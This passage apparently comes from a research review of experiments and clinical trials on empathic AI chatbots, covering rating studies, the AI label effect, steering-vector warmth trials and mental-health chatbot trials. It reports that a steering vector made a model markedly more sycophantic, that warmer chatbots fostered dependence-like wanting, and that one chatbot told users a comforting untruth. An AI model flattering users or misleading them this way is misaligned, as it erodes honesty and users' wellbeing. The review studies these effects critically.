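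The students could distinguish the high-empathy voices from the low-empathy ones, but rated them only 0.82 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings of the medium voices were not reliably different from those of either group. Differences between the voices accounted for only 1.5% to 2.5% of the variation in ratings, depending on the questionnaire, while differences between the students accounted for 46% to 63%. Some students rated every voice as warm and others rated every voice as cold.

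This result shows how much a rating can depend on the listener. With only two raters, as in the mental health study that Howcroft and colleagues pooled, replacing one could change the scores considerably. It would affect the comparison between AI and human replies less, if the same people rated both. The result doesn't show that tone matters little on a real helpline, because the researchers set the levels using their own judgement and synthetic voices may have a narrower range than human ones.

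### The AI label effect

Raters in most studies aren't told who wrote each reply, but people who use a chatbot usually know it is an AI. Researchers can test how this knowledge affects ratings by keeping the words the same and changing only the stated author.

*Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* (Morris, Kouddous and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment on Koko, an app where people post about a stressful situation and other users send short supportive replies. Other users wrote all the replies in the experiment, but the app told some people that the reply came from a robot. Of the 842 people told that someone had replied, 60.6% rated the reply "good" rather than "ok" or "bad", compared with 51.6% of the 440 people told it came from a robot. This is the AI label effect, a fall in perceived empathy when people learn or believe that a machine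 wrote the reply. The effect here was small, equivalent to a d of about 0.2.

The Koko experiment has an advantage over most later ones because its participants came to the app with their own problems. But they rated the quality of the reply on a three-point scale, and nobody asked them about empathy. The labels also differed in more than the stated author, because the robot introduced its reply with "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning, but here's a thought". Morris and colleagues hoped this modesty would make people more forgiving, but accept that it may have made them more critical. A human reply with a similar apology might also have received lower ratings.

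Yin and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, varied the author and the label of replies separately, to distinguish the effect of the words from the effect of the label. Participants described a complex situation in their lives and received a reply written by either a person or an AI, and labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), AI-written replies did better on every measure, including feeling heard, feeling understood and connection to the responder. Replies labelled as human also did better than replies labelled as AI. The recipients themselves did the rating, so the advantage of AI-written text isn't limited to ratings by third parties.

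*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Rubin, Li and colleagues, reports the largest set of label experiments, which Anat Perry led. In nine studies, 6,282 participants described emotional situations and received AI-written replies that the researchers attributed either to a person or to an AI. The AI label mainly lowered ratings of shared feeling and care, according to Harvard D3's summary of these experiments. Some people would wait days or weeks for a person's reply rather than get a chatbot's immediately, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

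It is harder to tell why people responded less warmly to supposedly human replies when they suspected AI help. Suspicion could have made them like a good reply less, as Perry's account of effort would predict. But a reply that seemed generic could also have made them suspect AI. The researchers didn't assign people to be suspicious, so the correlation doesn't show whether the suspicion or the poor impression came first.

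Interviews suggest why the AI label lowers ratings of shared feeling more than ratings of understanding. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) described a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation. Most thought it differed from human empathy mainly in resonating and caring, which they believed required inner experience. They didn't dismiss every part of AI empathy, and one participant described willingly pretending, saying "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that the chatbot has empathy because it's more comforting. People who think caring requires inner experience can still accept that a chatbot labelled as AI has understood them, but the label gives them a reason to discount a phrase like "my heart aches".

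Labelling a reply as AI-written seems to cancel its advantage in some studies but not in others. In two of the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, third-party raters knew which replies came from AI and still found them more compassionate. But Howcroft and colleagues cite a case in which AI-assisted replies in online emotional-support chats lost their lead once users learned about the AI. Third-party raters may care less about who wrote a reply than the person receiving it does. The pooled lead of 0.87 comes from studies in which almost none of the raters knew the source, so it probably overstates the lead that a properly labelled chatbot would have.

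### Choosing between human and AI empathy

In label experiments, the researchers decide who gets which reply. Wenger and colleagues let people choose. In their first experiment, participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", and read a reply that really did come from that source. Then they rated it. The AI replies came from GPT-4o. The researchers ran three more experiments with different participants, situations and human writers:

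| Experiment | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose human | AI's lead in ratings (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online adults | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (overall quality) |
| 2 | 196 students | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 (empathy) |
| 3 | 195 students | Highly rated writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 (empathy) |
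| 4 | 148 online adults, on their own lives | Strangers recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 (empathy) |

In all four experiments, people chose human replies more often but rated the AI replies higher. They also felt more heard after reading the AI ones. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". Participants always knew whether a reply came from a human or an AI, so the effect of the AI label was too small to cancel the AI's higher ratings, even when people were reading about their own lives.

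The preference for humans was consistent but modest. Participants chose AI about four times in ten, and in the first and fourth experiments a quarter of them chose it most of the time. With up to 20 choices, some may have alternated out of curiosity, which would move the figures towards 50%. The fourth experiment had almost the same result, even though alternating was less likely there. Each person made only six choices and knew that they would later receive replies to two of their own stories from the source they had picked.

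AI's lead in the ratings depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. It fell from 0.83 to 0.18 when selected writers and crisis responders replaced undergraduate assistants, although the situations also changed. This fits the pattern in the health care studies, where a chatbot's lead depended as much on the people it was compared with as on the chatbot. People also rated only the replies they had chosen. In the fourth experiment, the comparison covered the 119 people who had picked each source at least once and returned to rate both replies. People who always chose a human never rated an AI reply, and they may well have liked AI replies least.

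The experiments also tested Perry's argument about effort, with mixed results. Participants who thought more effort had gone into a reply found it more empathic and felt more heard. In the second and third experiments, this link was stronger for human replies than for AI ones, as one would expect if effort from a person has special meaning. But participants thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have answered as if the AI were a person, or may really have seen effort in the text. Liking a reply could also make it look more carefully written, which would explain the link in the opposite direction.

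People may choose human replies but rate AI ones more highly because they expect AI replies to be worse than they turn out to be. In that case, their choices should shift as they gain experience, but Daryl Cameron, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026) that people who used AI more often were no more willing to choose it. Another possible explanation is that people choose partly for the company of another person, which ratings of the message barely capture. AI replies did not reliably score higher than high-quality human ones on connection to the responder or on how authentic the reply felt. Someone who wants another person to know about her father's death can get that from even a clumsy human reply, but not from a polished AI one.

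All the human replies came from strangers, so the experiments can't show how a chatbot compares with a friend. Cameron says he might accept lower-quality empathy from someone he knows well. Joshua Wenger suggests in the same interview that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. The experiments always offered both human and AI replies, but someone having a panic attack at three in the morning may get no human reply until the next day.

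## Experiments on how people feel after an empathic reply

Few experiments have measured recipients' own mood or wellbeing while varying only the empathy of the reply. Both are needed to find out whether empathy made people feel better, because high ratings of a reply don't show that anyone did.

### Keeping the advice constant and varying the empathy

Suppose two chatbots both suggest that the woman in the car park ring a friend and breathe slowly for two minutes before going in. One also says it makes sense that this morning was too much. If researchers randomly assigned many people in her position to one chatbot or the other, any reliable difference in how the two groups felt would come from the added sentence. The researchers would need to ask people how they felt straight afterwards and again weeks later, because a lift in mood that faded by the evening would not show up in the later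 measurement.

In *Mental Health Chatbots*, Moshirpour, Moshirpour and Sun (2026) propose an experiment in which about 50 people would talk to a scripted chatbot with either an empathic or a neutral tone. Both versions would offer the same coping strategies, such as a grounding exercise, and the same notice that the chatbot is not a professional service. The empathic version would add validation, open questions and reflective remarks such as "It sounds like you've been carrying a lot lately". Participants would then rate how warm and caring the chatbot seemed. Without this manipulation check, a finding of no effect could just mean that people hadn't noticed the difference in tone.

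The main outcome would be the PETS score, and the experiment would also measure trust. Both are opinions of the chatbot, not measures of how participants feel, and there would be no follow-up. Researchers could easily add a mood question and a later PHQ-9, but the effects on these are likely to be smaller, so the experiment would need many more people. With 25 people per group, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, they would need nearly 400 per group.

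Tone is also hard to separate from content. One of the planned questions, "What part of that felt hardest?", prompts people to examine their problem, which might help them even if the chatbot asked it coldly.

Li and colleagues compared three versions of an exercise coach that were designed to differ in empathy but used the same language model and the same outline for each session. The most empathic version responded to openings for empathy, such as self-criticism, as health professionals tend to. When Gemini scored the conversations with EPITOME, the version instructed to avoid empathy scored clearly lower than the other two, which did not reliably differ. Participants' confidence and their intention to follow the advice rose faster with the most empathic version than with the least, by about 0.01 points a day on a five-point scale. However, their average scores on both measures were slightly,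 but not reliably, lower with the most empathic version. Participants also switched versions every week, so any lasting benefit from one version would have carried over into the next and made the versions harder to compare. One participant enjoyed the empathic version under mild stress but found its reflective questions overwhelming when the stress was worse.

Researchers can also vary the kind of empathy. In *The Effect of Empathic Expression Levels in Virtual Human Interaction* (2025), an on-screen character that expressed empathy through video got higher ratings for affective empathy than a neutral one, but not for cognitive empathy. The experimenters kept the coherence and meaning of the language constant, which may be why the cognitive ratings didn't differ. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive vs. emotional empathy*, compared the two kinds in a health-assistant chatbot.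 People who got the emotional version were more satisfied and more willing to use the chatbot again, with no notable difference between men and women. Social presence, roughly the sense of dealing with another social being, explained part of the effect. Emotional warmth may therefore do more than understanding to attract users, but the experiment didn't test whether it reduced their worry about their health.

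### Comforting people after social exclusion

*Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion* (de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas, 2020) tested whether a chatbot can improve mood. The experiment first made 128 people feel left out. Each participant wrote a profile for what looked like a social network with six other students, who were really scripts. The participant's profile got one "like", while the others got four on average. Positive feelings fell from 16.8 to 14.0 on a scale from 5 to 25, and negative feelings rose from 6.9 to 8.3.

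Half the participants then talked to Rose, a chatbot with an animated face and a synthetic voice. Rose made small talk, asked eight questions about the task, and sympathised when someone reported a bad feeling. The other half answered the same questions on a form that only acknowledged each answer, with lines such as "Thank you for your feedback". Everyone then rated how they felt at that moment from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). The Rose group averaged 3.77 and the form group 3.45, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations (p = .040). The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.72, so the true effect could be almost nothing or fairly large.

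Both groups could say that they felt ignored, so Rose's advantage probably didn't come from letting people express that feeling. But the form group had no chatbot, while the Rose group got a face, a voice, some jokes and a kind of company as well as sympathy. Any of these could have cheered them up. De Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing Rose with a chatbot that doesn't try to make people feel better. They expect that comparison to show a smaller effect.

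Some of Rose's sympathetic lines also used reappraisal, which means changing how someone feels about an event by changing how they interpret it. When people thought the other students had disliked their profile, Rose told them not to take it personally and that the others had surely been distracted. This might have worked just as well in a flat tone. The claim about distraction was also untrue, because the other students did not exist.

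The experiment can't show how far either group recovered, because the researchers used a different mood scale after the conversation to keep people from repeating their earlier answers. Both groups' average mood afterward was still below the neutral midpoint of 4. About a quarter of the participants said they hadn't felt excluded at all, but leaving them out made little difference to the result. The researchers didn't ask participants the next day how they felt.

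### Replies to imagined harassment

Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, studied replies to people facing verbal abuse online. Their 431 participants imagined that a stranger had sent them one of six comments, ranging from "You are a loser" to "You deserve to die", and that they had asked for support. Each then read three replies, one each from GPT-4o, a mental health professional and a lay person, and rated them from 1 to 7:

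| What participants rated | GPT-4o | Professionals | Lay people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | 4.95 | 4.23 | 4.11 |
| Emotional validation | 5.25 | 4.07 | 4.38 |
| Recommending action | 5.22 | 3.61 | 3.67 |
| Feeling heard | 5.43 | 4.15 | 4.39 |
| Feeling able to cope | 5.45 | 3.83 | 3.96 |
| Wellbeing (for example, feeling more relaxed) | 5.43 | 3.99 | 4.43 |

Participants felt more heard and more able to cope after GPT-4o's replies than after replies from professionals or lay people, and the differences were large. For coping, the effect size (d) was 1.15 compared with professionals and 1.10 compared with lay people. When participants compared the three replies side by side, 68% preferred GPT-4o's, rising to 81% for the severe comments.

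None of the participants was responding to abuse they had just received. The results were much the same among the 239 who had experienced online harassment, but they were also imagining the new comment. The question about past harassment also included comments that were merely rude. Someone who has just read a real death threat may be too frightened to take in a list of suggestions, or may badly want one.

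The AI replies also contained far more advice. Across the 3,652 replies that Bergner and colleagues collected, those from language models contained an average of 5.6 coping strategies, and those from people contained 1.3. GPT-4o's lead over the professionals was also larger for recommending action (1.61 points) than for perspective-taking (0.72). Bergner and colleagues count "action orientation" as one of three signals of empathic listening, but a reply can recommend blocking someone without showing any empathy. The coping scale also favours advice, since a cold reply with five strategies might have scored well on the item about helping the reader "make a plan of action and follow it".

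Bergner and colleagues propose that empathic language makes people feel heard, and that feeling heard makes them more confident of coping. Their statistical model is consistent with this, especially for the severe comments. But participants rated both at the same time, about the same reply, so the link could partly be a halo effect. Confidence could also come first, if people feel heard because the reply gives them something useful to do.

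The format probably put the professionals at a disadvantage. One professional replied to a severe comment by proposing to "process together" how it had made the person feel, but the experiment didn't allow further conversation. The professionals had written as if to a patient and the lay people as if to a friend, but participants read both kinds of reply as messages from an unspecified sender.

The project gives another reason to be careful with automated scores. GPT-4o rated perspective-taking 3.2 points higher in the language models' replies than in the professionals', on a scale from 1 to 7. Human participants rated a sample of the replies using different questions, and the gap in their ratings was only 0.7.

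### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied a chatbot's manner much more precisely and followed people for a month. The study recruited a sample of British adults that matched the census for age, gender and race, and did not require them to have a mental health problem.

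Researchers usually make a chatbot warmer or colder with written instructions. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), for example, they told one ChatGPT voice to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and another to be formal. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead, which changes the model's internal calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent the text so far. The researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm, sociable reply with a cold, formal one. They then searched for a single list of numbers, v, such that adding v to the activations at one layer made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made cold replies more likely. The steered model replaces each activation a with

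a + λv

where λ sets the dose. The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model (Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters) behaved as it normally would.

Steering is harder for users to undo than prompt instructions are. In simulations, a user asked the chatbot partway through the conversation to talk "like we're close friends" or to act more like a tool. Chatbots whose manner came from a prompt shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered ones hardly changed. In a separate study, 297 people found the chatbot steadily warmer as the steering got stronger, and about equally coherent at every strength.

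Kirk and colleagues varied a quality they call "relationship-seeking", which is broader than empathy and includes humour, displays of personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. A strongly relationship-seeking chatbot might tell the woman in the car park about a hard morning of its own, which would do little to show that it had understood hers. A good nurse could understand her without trying to become her friend. The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trial used. Some people may therefore have felt understood because the chatbot agreed with them.

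In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% finished. The researchers randomly assigned half to discuss personal topics such as health and relationships, and half to debate government policy. They also varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most outcomes. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

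The main results compare people who had the two warmer versions with people who had the two colder ones:

| Outcome | Scale | Warmer minus colder |
|---|---|---|
| Felt connected to and understood by the chatbot | 0–100 | +10.34 |
| Found the chatbot engaging | 0–100 | +7.40 |
| Found the chatbot helpful | 0–100 | +0.22 (no reliable difference) |
| Positive mood after a conversation | Percentage points | +2.53 |
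| Sad that the week's conversations were over | 0–100 | +6.04 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | 0–100 | +5.83 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | Standard deviations | 0.00 (no reliable difference) |
| Social health after four weeks | Standard deviations | +0.04 (no reliable difference) |

"Emotional health" combines short questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which is much stronger evidence of little or no effect than a null result from a small study. This estimate averages over everyone, including the half who debated policy. If warmth helped only people who talked about their own lives, their benefit would be about twice the average, but probably still no more than about 0.1 standard deviations, half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect.

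People's ratings of how understood they felt fell slightly, by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer ones. I estimate that this faster decline would have reduced the warmer versions' lead by only about two points over the month, leaving most of it intact.

The lift in mood faded more. Based on the published trends, the warmer versions' lead would have roughly halved over the 20 sessions. Ratings of how engaging the versions were changed most. The warmer versions led by 11 points in the first conversation but by only 4 in the twentieth, as people tired of them and came to like the colder versions more than they had at first.

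People found the chatbot most engaging and grew most attached to it at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5, and they liked it less at 1. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their chatbot at 0.28, which is fairly close to the most appealing dose.

The researchers also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to the early stages of dependence. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. When warm conversations about personal matters were compared with cold ones about policy, it was one more for every 11 people. These numbers need some caution, because the study measured wanting with a single question about feeling sad when the week's conversations ended, and the main analysis counted any upward or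 downward trend, however slight.

Talking about personal matters did not improve emotional health either. After four weeks, people who had done so scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who had debated policy. This very small difference doesn't mean that the personal conversations did harm. The personal group was no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy group was slightly better off. That comparison is weaker, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month of them. The published figures for the policy group also probably contain a misprint, since the estimate of 0.09 is almost at the bottom of its confidence interval (0.08 to 0.25).

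A month with a warmer version also made people more inclined to think that AI systems are conscious and have feelings, by about 5 points out of 100, although most still doubted it. A single session had no such effect. This complicates the idea that users of empathic chatbots are knowingly engaged in make-believe, because they may slowly find it more convincing.

### Momentary mood and lasting wellbeing

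Other experiments show a similar difference between how people feel right after a conversation and how they are weeks later. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people who had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot were happier right afterwards than people who had written journal entries. The experiment covered a single session and didn't separate the effect of empathy from the effects of the chatbot's other qualities.

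UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI "friend" called Sam, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. The researchers had designed Sam to be supportive, using principles from relationship science, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. However, the trial's leader, Ruo-Ning Li, told 404 Media that people do feel less lonely if researchers ask them right after a chat with AI.

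A fellow student offers more than empathic messages, though, since the two can meet for coffee and help each other. The trial is therefore good evidence that daily chatbot support didn't replace human contact for these students, but it provides little evidence about whether a less empathic chatbot would have done worse.

Good advice may not produce lasting gains either. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), some members of a representative British sample of 2,302 adults discussed personal matters with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Three-quarters of these participants followed its advice, but their wellbeing did not improve. Several researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worked on both this trial and Kirk's, so the two results are not fully independent.

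A brief lift in mood might not lead to lasting improvement, because ten minutes of comfort doesn't change the rest of a person's day. Comfort would be more likely to last if it led the person to do something, such as telling a colleague that they are still grieving. But it could also discourage people from reaching out. De Gennaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with a strong need to belong became less willing to seek out others after talking to a virtual agent, but only when the agent had been empathic. To find out which happens, researchers would need to record what people do in the hours after a conversation, as well as how they feel at the end of it.

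The participants in all of these experiments were students or members of the general public, and many probably had few symptoms, which left little room for improvement. For example, someone who scores 3 on the PHQ-9 at the start of a trial cannot improve by 5 points.

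## Clinical trials of mental health chatbots

A clinical trial that compares a chatbot with a waitlist can show whether the whole programme helped. To find out which part helped, researchers need to give the comparison group most of the same programme.

### Chatbots against a waitlist

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults through national advertising on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waitlist, and sent the Therabot group daily prompts to use it for four weeks.

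Among people with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell after four weeks by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points on the waitlist. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. The waitlist group therefore improved about 40% as much in the first four weeks without any chatbot. Heinz and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.85 to 0.90 for depression, which they calculated from odds ratios. Dividing the 3.5-point difference at four weeks by the standard deviation of the changes (about 6 points) gives a little under 0.6, a medium effect. Symptoms of anxiety and disordered eating also fell more with Therabot than on the waitlist.

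On average, users spent more than six hours with Therabot and rated their alliance with it 3.59 out of 5. Heinz and colleagues consider this comparable to the ratings patients give human therapists, but the therapist ratings come from other studies because the trial had no group that saw a therapist. The headline *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025) therefore claims more than the trial could show. A waitlist is still a realistic comparison for many people. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

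A chatbot app can also lift people's mood without reducing their symptoms. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 undergraduates at three American institutions an app called Flourish and put the rest on a waitlist. The app's chatbot, Sunnie, talks with students about their day and suggests activities such as writing down three good things or paying someone a compliment. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the waitlist group (d = 0.33) and a slightly larger drop in loneliness. The groups did not differ in negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. About 74% of the app group and 70% of the waitlist group completed the final survey.

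Most of these students had no clinical problem at the start, so their symptoms could not fall much. The benefits are also less certain than the list of improved outcomes suggests. For the main outcomes that improved, the p-values for whether the groups diverged over time were between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and another owns shares in it. The researchers reported no measure of alliance or perceived empathy, but they asked students what using the app was like. About 22% credited the chatbot with a benefit and 8% credited the activities.

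*Anna vs. Judith* (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026) found a strong alliance between participants and chatbots but no clear benefit. The study randomly assigned 102 Swedish adults with social anxiety to a waitlist or to one of two chatbots, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One chatbot offered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), with exercises such as facing feared situations. The other offered psychodynamic therapy, which focuses on feelings a person avoids and patterns in their relationships. Participants who used a chatbot didn't know which type of therapy it offered.

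After four weeks, social anxiety had fallen substantially in both chatbot groups, but it had also fallen in the waitlist group. Neither chatbot was reliably better than waiting (d = 0.43 for the psychodynamic one and 0.18 for the CBT one). With only 34 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Dropout was also higher in the chatbot groups, where 35% (psychodynamic) and 29% (CBT) didn't complete the assessment, compared with 15% of the waitlist group.

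A month later, the psychodynamic group scored 7.9 points lower than the waitlist on a scale from 0 to 68, a statistically significant difference. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest a delayed effect, but the psychodynamic group had scored 2.3 points lower before treatment. Subtracting that leaves a difference of about 5.6 points, slightly less than the CBT group's 6.2, which was not significant. The two chatbots therefore probably worked about equally well, and it remains uncertain whether either worked better than being on the waitlist.

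### Why a programme's success doesn't show that its empathy works

A trial that compares a chatbot with a waitlist measures the combined effect of everything the chatbot provides, because the waitlist group gets none of it. For someone who is grieving, this could include daily reminders to open the app, writing about their loss, a breathing exercise, a suggestion to ring a friend, and replies telling them that their grief makes sense.

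Four factors are especially hard to separate from empathy. The first is technique, since exercises for questioning gloomy thoughts can help even when they come from a book. Attention may help too, because spending ten minutes describing a problem could make it clearer, whoever is listening. Participants also know that they are getting a new treatment, and they may report fewer symptoms if they expect it to work. Finally, reminders bring people back to the chatbot on days when they would rather not think about how they feel.

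In a passage quoted by Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), Therabot's designers describe deliberately combining evidence-based techniques with "important nonspecific factors", the researchers' term for things that most therapies share, such as a good relationship with the therapist. That is sensible if the aim is to help people, but it means we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. The techniques could account for three points of Therabot's 3.5-point advantage and everything else for half a point, or the other way round.

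Testing a single ingredient also takes many more people than testing a package. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a trial with two groups needs roughly this many people in each:

n ≈ 16 ÷ d²

A trial needs about 44 people per group to detect an effect size of 0.6 for a chatbot as a whole. If empathy accounted for 0.1 of that 0.6, a trial testing empathy alone would need about 1,600 per group. Small trials can therefore detect a chatbot's overall benefit but are far too small to show whether empathy contributed to it.

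The effects of empathy and exercises may also not simply add up. Empathy might not reduce depression directly, but it might persuade people to keep doing exercises that reduce it. In that case, an empathic chatbot without exercises would fail, and one with exercises but no empathy might also fail if its users quit in the first week. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to one of four versions, with or without exercises and with or without empathic replies. If the explanation is right, empathic replies should help only in the versions with exercises.

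### One chatbot against another

Kuta and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested whether a therapy chatbot does better than a general one. They analysed 147 English-speaking adults who were not being treated for any psychiatric condition. For three weeks, 44 were meant to have three sessions a week with ChatMind, which practises solution-focused therapy by asking about a problem and then helping the user find a small step that would improve matters. Another 60 were told to talk to ordinary ChatGPT just as often, as if it were a therapist. The remaining 43 only filled in questionnaires.

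| Outcome | ChatMind compared with no treatment | ChatGPT compared with no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 2.7 points lower (d = 0.47) | 2.5 points lower (d = 0.44) |
| Depression severity and impairment (ODSIS) | d = 0.25, not reliable | d = 0.12, not reliable |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | d = 0.37, not reliable | d = 0.27, not reliable |
| Wellbeing (WHO-5) | d = 0.12, not reliable | d = 0.20, not reliable |

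The two chatbots differed by only 0.2 points on the PHQ-9, but the 95% confidence interval is wide enough that either one could be better by about 0.4 standard deviations. The improvement with each chatbot was also smaller than 3.3 points, which Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest change that matters clinically.

Dropout makes the results harder to trust. According to the paper's text, 92 people completed the final questionnaires, with similar completion rates in all three groups, but the participant table counts only 71 and lists dropout as 66% for ChatMind, 47% for ChatGPT and 44% for the untreated group. If the table is right, the ChatMind result depends heavily on statistical assumptions about the people who left. Participants who felt positive about AI at the start were more likely to stay, so the remaining participants may also have had higher expectations.

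The trial did not measure empathy or alliance. If plain ChatGPT really does as well as a structured therapy programme, the structure adds little, and the benefit probably comes from something the two share. That could be their sympathetic manner, but it could also be regular conversation, practical suggestions or the novelty of a new treatment. The comparison would be a better test of empathy if one of the chatbots had been unsympathetic.

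In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) came closer to varying empathy, though they did not measure symptoms. They randomly assigned 160 American adults to one of two versions of Woebot, a chatbot that teaches CBT techniques. One version followed rules and used prepared text, while the other had the same features but used a language model to interpret what people wrote and compose replies. Neither the participants nor the trial's statistician knew who had which version.

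When a user described a problem, Woebot gave its interpretation and prompted the user to say whether it was right. The researchers counted how often users said yes. In one exchange, a user said that the day had been stressful and that they were depressed. Woebot suggested that the stress had left them feeling down, and the researchers counted the user's reply, "pretty much", as a success.

| Measure after two weeks | Language model | Rules |
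|---|---|---|
| Problems that users said Woebot had understood | 98% (286 of 292) | 69% (178 of 258) |
| Bond with Woebot (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24 |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |

Campellone and colleagues call the first measure "empathic listening", but it covers only a basic kind of cognitive empathy. A reply that slightly rephrased the user's words would usually get a yes. The measure also doesn't account for tone. When one user wrote only that they were "hungover", the language model replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". Still, the recipients judged the replies themselves, which is better than asking third parties, and the gap between the two versions was very large.

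The bond scores did not differ at all, so being understood much more often did not make people feel closer to the chatbot. Perhaps users forgive misunderstandings when they can easily correct them. They may also have based their bond ratings on Woebot's friendly personality, which was similar in both versions. The trial was too short and too small to rule out a modest difference. Woebot's company paid for it and employed the researchers. Because nobody measured depression or anxiety, the trial cannot show whether the more accurate replies helped people.

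The closest thing to a clinical test of empathic replies is a Japanese trial of online CBT, reported in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (Sekizawa et al., 2026). The trial recruited 1,187 adults, most of them with mild symptoms of depression or none. About a third joined a waitlist, and the rest took the same six-week course of weekly videos and an exercise in questioning negative thoughts. For half of those taking the course, an animated character responded to what they wrote in the exercise with sympathetic messages and a matching expression, and also advised them on how to fill it in. For the other half, the character kept a neutral face and said things like "Uh-huh". Participants in both groups knew only that their course used "the latest technology".

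The sympathetic feedback kept more people involved. About half of each group took part at first, but by the sixth week participation had fallen to a little over 40% with the feedback and around 30% without it. In the feedback group, 47.5% attended at least three weekly sessions, compared with 39.8% of the other group.

Depression improved no more with the feedback than without it. Three months after the course, PHQ-9 scores averaged 7.37 with the feedback, 7.17 without it and 7.86 on the waitlist. None of these differences was statistically significant. Judging by the published margins of error, the feedback is unlikely to have lowered the average score by more than about 0.4 points. The effect on people who used the course could be larger, since many people assigned to it hardly started.

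If empathy helps only by keeping people in a programme, its benefit is limited by how well the programme works. In this trial, better attendance would have made little difference to depression. Among people with symptoms who attended at least three sessions, PHQ-9 scores in the course without feedback had dropped by about one point relative to the waitlist at week seven. If the course caused that drop, getting another eight people in every hundred to attend would lower the group's average by less than 0.1 points.

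So and colleagues go further and call empathic feedback a "key mechanism" for keeping people engaged. They found that people who received a sympathetic message in the first week had about ten times the odds of taking part later. But only people who did an exercise that week could receive one, and those who start an exercise are more likely to do the next one. The analysis adjusted for age, symptoms and several other characteristics, but not for whether someone had started an exercise. The difference in attendance between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence, although it can't show whether the sympathy or the advice was responsible.

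They also report that, at three months, fewer people in the feedback group than on the waitlist scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. This comparison included only those in the feedback group who had attended at least three sessions, but the waitlist was not filtered in a similar way. People who keep attending a course may differ from those who stop, so this selection could explain the result.

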